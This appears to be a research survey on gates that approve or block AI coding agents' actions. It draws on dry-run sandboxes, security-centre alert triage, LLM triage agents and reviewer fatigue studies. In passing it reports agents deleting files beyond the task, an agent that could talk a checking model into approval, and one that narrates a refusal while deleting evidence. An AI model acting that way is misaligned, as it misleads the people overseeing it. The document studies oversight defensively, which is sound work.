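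Asking an agent for a reason seems a lot like asking a user for their last login location, because a fluent model can give a plausible answer whether or not the action is safe. There seem to be no published pass rates for stated reasons on harmless and harmful actions. The nearest evidence is in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents 102 pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and the same command, but in one, the tool that the command runs also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. An agent that has not looked inside the tool would give the same reason in both cases, so no gate could tell them apart by the reason.

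Wu and colleagues varied the information they gave a model that approved or blocked each command. Giving it the full conversation, including the user's request, the agent's messages and earlier results, reduced harm compared with giving it the command alone. But the model also blocked more of the harmless tasks, 61.8% instead of 52.0%.

An agent's words can also differ from its actions. *Lumen-bench* (2026) treats this as a category of violation and describes how a model could narrate a careful refusal and then call the tool that deletes the evidence. Anthropic's gate avoids the problem by ignoring the agent's words. According to Finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, the software removes the agent's own text before the checking model reads the record, leaving the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Backslash Security explains that the agent could otherwise talk the checking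 model into approving.

An agent's reasons are more useful when the gate can check them. If the agent says the sixty files are build output, the gate can delete them from a copy of the project, compile the copy and see whether the files come back.

### Trying the command first

Before each command, Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace. It then runs the command there with the network switched off, records what happens and condenses the recording into a short report of files changed, connections attempted and secrets read. A separate model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output, so the command runs only once. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was blocked.

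The table shows how the approving model did with different information. With no gate at all, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

| What the approving model saw | Harmless tasks without a block | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmful share / harmless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | 48.0% | 44.1% | 0.92 |
| Command and conversation | 38.2% | 17.6% | 0.46 |
| The same, with predicted effects | 38.2% | 3.9% | 0.10 |
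| The same, with observed effects | 99.0% | 7.8% | 0.08 |

The last column corresponds only roughly to the change in the odds after a pass, because a dangerous task can end well for other reasons, for example if the agent never runs the tool. Predicted and observed effects come out about equal on this measure, but the model blocked 63 of the 102 harmless tasks with predictions and one with observations.

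This makes a failed dry run far more informative than a failed login challenge. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the harmless ones, so a block multiplies the odds of harm by more than 80. That factor is uncertain because there was only one false block, but it would still be about 16 if the false-block rate were at the top of its plausible range. Failing the text-message code multiplies the odds of an attack by only 2.5.

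That matters when harm is rare. In the earlier worked example, the first check flagged 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. If a dry run did as well on these flags as it did on the paired tasks, it would leave about 18 for people to review, including 7 or 8 of the harmful ones. That is within a budget of 100 reviews, but one or two more harmful actions would get through. With predicted effects instead of a dry run, people would still have to review more than 600. Real flags will be messier than the paired tasks, so 18 is optimistic.

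The sandbox added little delay, about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one, on top of about three seconds for the model's decision. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 risky coding tasks, Caper reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%. But the share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask the user.

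A dry run only works for effects that the gate can contain and reverse. The PocketOS deletion was a call to a cloud provider. A sandbox without network access would have revealed the attempted connection, and a recording proxy could have captured the request, but neither would have shown what the provider would delete. Sending an email has the same problem. Wu and colleagues did not test against anyone who deliberately adapts to the dry run, so their figures apply best to honest mistakes and to tools with hidden side effects.

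When a gate cannot rehearse an action, it could use a model to predict the consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this with four models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). On digital workflows, blocking actions because of their predicted consequences improved all four models' safety scores, but three models completed less of their work. The agents also used 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. In simulated household tasks, one model completed more tasks safely and the other three completed fewer safely.

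Some of the safety gains persisted even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions. Perhaps being made to reconsider an action helps a little regardless of the warning's content. If so, a gate's designer could easily credit the prediction for gains that a much simpler interruption would have produced.

### Narrower permissions and delays

A narrower permission lets the agent proceed but limits the damage it can do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access by default and can usually touch only the current workspace. It has to request approval for anything beyond that. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing model's approval covers the requested action without widening the agent's standing permissions.

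A narrow permission interferes little with harmless work, since almost 93% of the Codex actions in the earlier snapshot never needed to leave the sandbox. It is harder to say how many harmful actions it stops. Wu and colleagues point out that most of the harms in their benchmarks take place inside the workspace and would therefore never reach the Codex reviewer. Deleting the sixty files would not reach the reviewer either. The boundary is therefore a weak test of whether an action is harmful, though it limits the size of the loss. A permission designed around the task could be a better test. For example, if the agent may delete only files that also exist in a backup, cleaning up build output requires one extra copy, while an attempt to delete a colleague's only draft fails.

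Delay is the least studied of the four, and none of the agent studies above appears to have measured it on its own. Time limits matter for logins. Codes from an authenticator app expire within a minute, while codes in text messages can last for hours or days. Doerfler and colleagues suggest this may be one reason phishers had more success with text messages. But an agent can wait ten minutes as easily before a harmful action as before a harmless one, so by the odds test, a delay alone gives the gate no information.

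A delay can still help if someone uses the time. For example, the protocol could notify the programmer and run the command unless they object. If programmers reacted like the people in the login study, about a fifth of them would stop a harmful action when given two days to respond. Programmers might well do better because they know their own projects, but a ten-minute delay at night would probably stop very few harmful actions.

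## How security operations centres sort alerts

A delay helps only if someone examines the held action in time. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have this problem on a much larger scale. Their software raises far more alerts than anyone can read, and much of their work is deciding which ones to ignore.

### One alert from start to finish

At 3:44 a.m. on November 10, 2021, a server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds, which triggered the monitoring tool's rule for detecting network scans and raised an alert. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the attack in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* and reported that someone had entered the server two minutes before the alert through a database account with no password.

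Software usually filters, groups and ranks alerts before a person reads them. Filtering deals with alerts that don't need a person. For example, a router at NCSA automatically blocks addresses whose behaviour matches well-understood attacks. It blocked the intruder's scans of other NCSA machines, but not the server's scans of machines outside NCSA.

Grouping joins alerts that probably have the same cause. The monitoring tool had already turned 250 connections into one alert, and by 7:11 a.m. the server had triggered 1,100 alerts that an analyst could treat as one case. Ranking puts the most urgent or unusual cases first. The average machine on the network triggered 0.14 alerts in four hours, so this server belonged at the top of any list. Even so, an analyst did not recognise the attack and cut the server off until 7:11.

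Many centres divide their analysts into tiers. First-tier analysts read the alerts that get through and either close or escalate them. They are typically junior, according to *‘Give Me Structure’* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023). The second tier investigates escalated alerts, and the third does forensic work and hunts for unnoticed attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026).

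Kersten and colleagues worked with a commercial centre to write down the evidence that a first-tier analyst should collect:

- Relevance: how specific and how old the detection rule is, and whether the centre is supposed to monitor this machine at all.
- Other alerts: how often the same alert has come up before, how it turned out, and what else happened around the same time.
- Context: what the machine is for, what it sent and received, and whether its behaviour has changed since.
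- Attack evidence: which attack this would be, who is behind it, and whether it succeeded.

The NCSA server had downloaded three files and then started scanning strangers' machines, which was suspicious from the context alone. A second-tier analyst would then work out how far the attack had spread and how to contain it. NCSA staff confirmed at about 8:10 that one of the files was malicious, extracted the attacker's addresses from the logs, and blocked outside access to the database on certain servers that evening. Six weeks later, they restored a copy of the server for forensic analysis.

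Kersten and colleagues tested their procedure by giving 80 alerts to each of ten newly hired first-tier analysts, five trained in the procedure and five working as usual. The analysts without the procedure misjudged 15 of 44 alerts that deserved escalation (34%), while those with it misjudged 5 of 44 (11%). Both groups misjudged about 5% of the other alerts. The procedure may explain only part of the difference, because the researchers didn't assign analysts to the groups at random and the group using the procedure had extra training. Still, junior analysts who wrongly close a third of the important alerts are a weak safeguard, and their attention also declines under a heavy load.

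### How many alerts, and how few attacks

Yang and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that NCSA's network monitoring produced between 2018 and 2022. The centre received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020, and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, with automatic blocking in place. The blocking doesn't explain the whole drop, because the earlier period included a wave of botnet scanning and the centre had also improved its rules.

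In the later period, the router handled 45% of the alerts. That left almost 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Kersten and colleagues estimated that a first-tier analyst needs ten minutes per alert, so reading them all would have taken about 2,300 hours a day.

The researchers then looked for the causes of the 14.4 million alerts in this period. Successful attacks caused 0.01% of them, failed attempts caused 27%, and "benign triggers", mostly correct detections of activity that the organisation permits, caused 49%. The researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%.

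The 0.01% figure makes attacks look easier to find than they are. It covers 1,114 alerts from three attacks, and 1,101 of those came from the database break-in. Of the other two attacks, one raised 12 alerts and the other raised one. Excluding the break-in, about one alert in a million came from a successful attack.

Network monitoring raised no useful alert for four of the 11 successful attacks on NCSA during the four years. Account owners discovered two of the four, and other people or tools found the remaining two. All four involved a stolen account, where an attacker's activity can look much like the owner's.

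NCSA is a research centre with an unusually open network, and the study covers only network alerts, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. Still, the study's alerts come from several years of real traffic, so it is a much better guide to the base rate than a test set.

### Three things called a false positive

Security staff often call every alert without a successful attack behind it a false positive. This covers at least three situations:

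- A misfire is an alert with no security event behind it. One analyst described a customer that sells a kind of folding table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.
- A benign trigger is a correct detection of something the organisation permits. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that a company knowingly keeps for an old system.
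- A failed attempt is a real attack that did no damage, such as a stranger guessing passwords without success.

A misfire means the rule needs improving, a benign trigger means the organisation needs to record what it permits, and a failed attempt means the source needs to be blocked. An operator can't tell from a single false positive rate which of these responses is needed. The false alarm rate of an agent's gate has a similar weakness, because it combines misfires with benign triggers.

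The folding table comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often reported events that had not happened, and two disagreed. The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. One lead analyst said 99% of alerts were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Asking practitioners what they meant by "false positive" revealed that most of these alarms were benign triggers.

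The 99% figure is one person's impression, and the conclusion about benign triggers rests on the experience of a few practitioners. Yang and colleagues' count broadly supports that conclusion, but about 2.7 million of their 7.1 million benign triggers were routine messages, such as reports that logging had failed. Without those, benign triggers make up about 30% of all alerts, only slightly more than failed attempts. The true share could be higher, because the researchers counted an alert as a benign trigger only when they had clear evidence.

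Failed attempts should probably count for more at an agent's gate than in a security centre. Strangers probe NCSA constantly, and about three quarters of the attacking addresses were active on only one day. An agent that tries to read a password file and is refused will still propose the next action. Honest agents also run into permission errors, so one refusal means little, but several related ones should raise the risk score. Even at NCSA, the attacker behind the database break-in had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, setting off five alerts.

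### Why exceptions are safer than a higher threshold

If many flags are correct detections of permitted activity, raising the threshold is a poor remedy because it removes low-scoring alerts whether or not anyone has a harmless explanation for them. An exception removes only the alerts that fit a known harmless explanation.

At NCSA, outside companies hired to test the defences set off 2.7 million alerts, or 19% of the total. A list of those companies' addresses was enough to identify these alerts. If NCSA had instead ignored every server with fewer than 20 alerts in a day, it would still have caught the database break-in, which raised many alerts, but it would have missed the attack that raised 12 alerts and the one that raised a single alert.

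The same reasoning applies to the sixty files that a coding agent wants to delete. Raising the threshold for flagging deletions makes it easier for the agent to delete build output, but also a colleague's only draft. An exception for files that the compiler can regenerate, within the project the user named, covers the build output but not the draft.

Exceptions often depend on information that detection tools don't have. Alahmadi and colleagues heard about an analyst who was puzzled by a customer's lack of traffic on a Friday until someone realised that the customer kept different working hours. Another team investigated heavy traffic between two companies and found that one had just bought the other. A third investigated a large amount of strange traffic from a new security tool, which the networking team at the next desks had installed without telling anyone. At NCSA, the most persistent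 "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be a test scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented.

None of this research directly compared exceptions with higher thresholds. Exceptions are also risky because an intruder who takes over a testing company's machine gets its exception too. An exception is safer if it names the machine, the activity and the hours, and if it expires when the work ends. An exception for an agent should depend on facts the gate can check, such as whether a backup exists.

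Automatic blocking also requires this knowledge. NCSA's router acts only on patterns in which the centre has high confidence, yet 39% of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. Briefly blocking a hired tester may not matter much, but a gate on an AI agent's actions with the same share of benign triggers would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

### Whether analysts can explain their decisions

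Writing a good exception requires knowing why an alert is harmless. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested whether 12 full-time analysts at a European centre could explain their decisions. The analysts had 30 minutes for six cases drawn from their own centre's past alerts. Using their normal tools, they decided whether each case was a real security problem and wrote down why.

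The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%), but correctly explained only 22 of those 60 (31% of all decisions). The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six cases were harmless and an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. In one case, the alerts came from developers' traffic that a firewall rule explicitly allowed. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed it, but only one of them could explain why.

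In the published answers, two analysts who judged the same case agreed about 77% of the time, though agreement varied a lot between cases. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless. But when an internal machine tried to contact a server that controls malware, nine saw a real problem and three dismissed it.

Time pressure may account for some of the poor explanations, and analysts can understand a case without explaining it well in writing. But analysts also complained that information was missing when almost all of it was in the logs or in the centre's database of machines. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who would explain a case correctly. The best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the database.

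So an approval on its own is weak evidence about which similar actions an agent's gate should allow next time. A programmer might approve the sixty deletions because the files are build output, because a backup exists, or because the programmer is in a hurry. The gate could ask the reviewer to mark the fact that decided the approval. That takes a few seconds and gives the operator something to check before turning the approval into an exception.

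### Language models as first-tier analysts

Several research groups have tried giving the first tier's work to language models. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built the ALERT-BENCH benchmark from four days of recorded activity on a test network. A model receives one alert, searches the surrounding records, and decides whether to close or escalate it. The sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack.

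They compared five common ways of organising a model's work, ranging from a few quick searches to repeated investigations followed by a vote. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The approaches sent only 8.5% to 14% of the alerts to people, but they missed 40% to 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest approach, a few quick searches, performed best. It classified about 93% of all alerts correctly but still missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, so accuracy is a poor measure for this job.

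The models often made the mistake of treating an empty search as a sign of safety, though a search can come back empty because the model looked in the wrong place. One step-by-step search approach dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30% when at least one search found something. The models also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a closed alert may never be reviewed again.

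Tsegai and colleagues then designed a multi-agent system, AIDA, to avoid these mistakes. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. A third decides, and it may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity is harmless or the search was thorough enough. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Each alert took about 13 seconds to process and cost about 11 cents.

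AIDA seems to miss fewer attacks mainly because of how its first agent collects evidence. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, that agent alone caught as many attack alerts as the whole system did, using less than a fifth of the tokens. The other two agents reduced the number of harmless alerts sent to people from five to one. The researchers had adjusted the agents' instructions using other alerts from the same recording, but AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording.

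Nearly all the attack alerts in the main test came from two kinds of website scan, and AIDA missed four of the five that did not. Its false alarm rate was low: it sent 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts to people. At that rate, NCSA's analysts would see about 160 of its 13,800 alerts a day, and on most days none of them would be a successful attack. Nine people could manage that number if the result holds on real alerts.

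*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports similar results for simpler designs. A language model judged alerts from two-day test runs and closed about 90% of the false positives, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection software had caught no longer appeared in the analysts' queue.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), another multi-agent system, gives each type of alert to a specialised agent and escalates if any of them finds cause for concern. On recorded investigations from working security centres, its reported false positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single model with the same tools. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real problems caught with the share of escalations that are real, was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the single model. The published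 results do not separately give the share of attacks missed, which an operator would most want to know. CORTEX also took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single model took 45 seconds. That is fast for a security centre, but too slow for a gate to use on more than a small share of an agent's actions.

What counts as harmless also changes over time. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that updates its criteria. The system uses analysts' past decisions at a large company to write instructions for closing alerts, then revises them repeatedly. It accepts only a version that would have caught every threat in a set of 100 past alerts. If no version passes, people continue to handle all the alerts.

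The researchers tested the resulting instructions on 150 later alerts of each of four types. The last column follows from their reported accuracy:

| Type of alert | Threats in the test | Threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 0% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 19% | 76% |
| Stolen login credentials | 19 | 0% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% | 98% |

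The results for suspicious programs show that a perfect record on past alerts does not guarantee one on later alerts. The last row looks best but is weak evidence, because a system that missed 40% of such threats would still have about an 8% chance of catching all five. The "threats" are also just the alerts that the company's analysts chose to escalate. If those analysts are wrong as often as the ones in Moosmann and colleagues' study, the system will learn some of their mistakes and the test will score those mistakes as correct.

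None of these four studies tested its system on live alerts. They used replayed recordings, past cases or test runs, so wrongly closing an alert had no real consequences. This is typical of the field. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for sorting alerts and found that only a small subset had evidence from working security centres.

### What a gate can copy

A security centre mostly deals with things that have already happened, whereas a gate has to decide before an action runs. NCSA responded more than three hours after the first alert, which would be too late to stop a nine-second deletion. But much of the sorting can be done before the action or between sessions.

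A gate can group related actions so that a person makes one decision instead of many. If the agent deletes the sixty files with sixty commands, the programmer should get one request that covers them all. The request should list every file, and the approval should cover only those files. A request to "delete unused files" would leave out which files are affected. NCSA's monitoring tool lost similar detail when it saved space by summarising scans of many machines in a single alert. For almost half of the alerts in the later period, this left no record of which machines were the targets. Grouping can also reveal danger that no single action shows, for example when an agent reads a customer list, compresses it and then contacts an unfamiliar address.

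The gate should attach context before it involves a person. Most of what a first-tier analyst collects has a counterpart for agents. The gate can automatically look up the user's request, the state of the files, what the agent did just before, and how similar requests turned out. It should also record when a search finds nothing, but not treat that as evidence that the action is safe, since someone may need a file even if the search finds no owner.

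Finally, the operator can track how each rule's alerts turn out, recording misfires, permitted actions, failed attempts and real harm separately. At NCSA's rate of attacks, nobody would expect 500 alerts to include a real attack, so 500 alerts without real harm are weak grounds for deleting a rule. It is usually better to look for a benign trigger that explains most of them and write an exception for it.

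The record should include harm that no rule caught. After an intruder used a stolen NCSA account to mine cryptocurrency without setting off any alert, the centre wrote a rule for that behaviour. Later, someone with an internal account started mining Bitcoin on the centre's machines, and the centre caught the attack from the single alert it raised.

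## Why reviewers miss more as requests pile up

Grouping and exceptions reduce the number of requests that reach a person, but someone still has to read the rest. Alert fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention and accuracy as mostly harmless requests accumulate. The term covers at least four distinct problems: reviewers get tired, they stop reading prompts they have seen many times, they rarely see anything harmful, and they run out of time. These problems need different remedies, since a break may help a tired reviewer but doesn't change how rarely harmful actions appear.

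### Tiredness

In the psychologist Mackworth's classic experiments, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and had to notice when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same decline in real work by analysing how 360 experts read mammograms (breast X-rays) from more than a million women in England.

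The experts found about the same share of cancers right after a break as they did after reading 200 women's mammograms, which took most of them over two hours. They also raised fewer false alarms as they went on. They recalled 4.66% of women for more tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes the randomised trial that produced the data. Two experts read every batch, and in one arm they read it in opposite orders so that each would be fresh for different women's mammograms. This made no difference in short work sessions.

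These experts chose their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. A programmer whose agent keeps interrupting other work has less control, so tiredness could matter more for them. But the mammography results are a good reason not to assume accuracy must fall after some fixed number of reviews.

### Habituation

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after a run of similar requests.

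In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked the behavior of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Reviewers approved 30.1% of requests in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

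The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over the same months. But this was not an experiment, and the agents may have written better code by the end, which would justify approving more and commenting less. The typical wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog, so some of the change may come from lack of time.

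### Rarity

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they aren't tired. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together, so half the cases in that session had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal work than in the later session. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

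*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. One explanation is that people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner.

This differs from missing a brief jump of a clock hand. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A permission prompt does too. In the earlier worked example, 9 of the 1,009 flagged actions were harmful, which makes them about as rare as the targets in the baggage task.

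### Lack of time

A programmer who gets 100 prompts a day and spends three minutes on each needs five hours to review them. Few people have that much time, so even an alert programmer will only glance at many prompts. An interviewee with a three-hour deadline told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or only partly read an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

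These are self-reports, and they don't show how many harmful actions people would catch with more time. Experiments on rare targets suggest that extra seconds alone may not help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that others have tried making people wait before answering, which did not eliminate the problem. A gate that greys out the "approve" button for ten seconds may therefore only annoy reviewers and delay their approval.

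### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of how people review an agent's actions. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that judges each action) replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

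The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it caused no damage because only the text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures for the disagreements make it possible to fill in the rest:

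| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful cases and knew why each was doubtful, but the experiment did not test that.

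Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. The decline in testers' refusals explains only a small part of the misses. If they had kept refusing 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved more than 870. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, perhaps because they arrived with a habit of approving or did not expect anything dangerous.

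The decline could also partly reflect differences between testers. Those who approve everything without reading get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among testers who had already seen 50.

The 13.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch in their own work, because the testers had no code of their own at stake. Anthropic also makes the product that performed better, and it published the result to explain why it was making that product the default. The published comparison omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same sessions, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, in Anthropic's earlier tests, the false alarm rate was 0.4%, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the classifier's score.

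Even so, developers would have to be several times more careful with their own code to match the classifier on commands like these. But Simon Willison noted on his blog that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, so it isn't safe enough to rely on alone.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and developers may prefer manual approval when the work is riskier.

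### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 deserved a refusal. Inferring inattention from an approval rate also requires knowing how many of the requests were bad, which is why the experiment with a planted command is much more informative.

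The refusals are also hard to interpret. Users refuse 3% of prompts, which is probably far more than the share that are dangerous, so users presumably refuse many prompts because they want the agent to do something else.

The approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have turned off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

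*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). So if approval requests are too frequent, users may stop reviewing altogether, which is worse than skimming.

Habit also makes past approvals an even weaker guide to what a gate should allow. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect only fatigue or a deadline. A gate that learned from the testers in Anthropic's experiment would have learned to allow most of the dangerous commands.

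### Whether fewer, larger decisions get better review

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. This suggests that people read plans more carefully than permission prompts, though it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started.

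*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in working systems show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file edits give people much more information. Users may respond to the clearer presentation of plans as much as to having fewer decisions to make.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested one way to reduce the number of prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the actions that a model had not already allowed. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending,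 deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model screens first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who set rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved every action, but they blocked less overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the action came up, and then they usually approved it. Perhaps setting rules made them feel protected.

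The sessions involved only about two minutes of decisions, so participants had no time to get tired, and bad actions were far from rare, at 7 in 18. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass. The study therefore can't rule out that fewer prompts help over a long working day, but it does show that reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions on those that remain.

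A large decision based on a vague plan has the same problem as a grouped request that doesn't list its files. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may force a restart. A reasonable compromise is to have the person approve a detailed plan and ask again only if the agent tries to go beyond it.

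### Modelling a reviewer who gets overloaded

How many actions should a gate send to someone whose attention runs down? Turan explored this with a simple model in which a reviewer catches every dangerous action until the load passes a capacity *C*. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%:

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and a fifth of them from the 65th onwards.

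Turan applied this to the set of 125 difficult actions. If the gate escalates too few, it allows dangerous ones itself. If it escalates too many, harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive. The best choice in the simulation lies in between:

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Harm let through at that share | Harm let through if all are escalated |
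|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges assuming this decline rather than measuring it. The table shows what would follow if reviewers behaved this way, so an operator shouldn't copy 64% into a real gate. The test set is also unusual, since Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. And Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even when fresh, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Even so, reviewing a harmless action has a downside beyond the time it takes if it leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next one.

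Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use a more detailed curve in a system called FALCON, which divides cases between an AI and a person. The person's accuracy *w* first rises during a warm-up and then declines in an S-shaped curve:

- During the warm-up: *w*(*n*) = start + (peak − start) × (*n*/*a*)²
- After the warm-up: *w*(*n*) = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *h*)))

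Here *n* is the number of cases the person has handled, *a* is the length of the warm-up, *h* is the midpoint of the decline, and *k* is its steepness. Cases that the AI handles do not count toward *n*, so they do not tire the person. For one set of values in the paper and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 80% and peaks at 95% after 5 cases. It is still about 94% after 50, but falls to about 73% after 100 and 50% after 150.

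FALCON learns by trial and error whether to give each image to the AI or the person, taking into account how many the person has already handled. Zhang and colleagues compared it with four methods that assume a person's accuracy never changes, using accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work. On four sets of images, FALCON beat the best of the other methods by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. When they trained and tested the methods on one pattern of fatigue at a time, the lead was 0.8 points for a person who hardly tired and 5.0 points for one who tired quickly.

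All the people in these experiments were simulated. In one test, the researchers replaced their own curve with one from real radiologists, whose detection rate had fallen from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but they still simulated the answers. The results show that tracking a reviewer's workload helps if reviewers tire in roughly this way. The English mammography experts did not tire this way, even though they read up to 200 women's images without a break. Neither model includes the effect of rare targets, which may matter more for an agent's gate.

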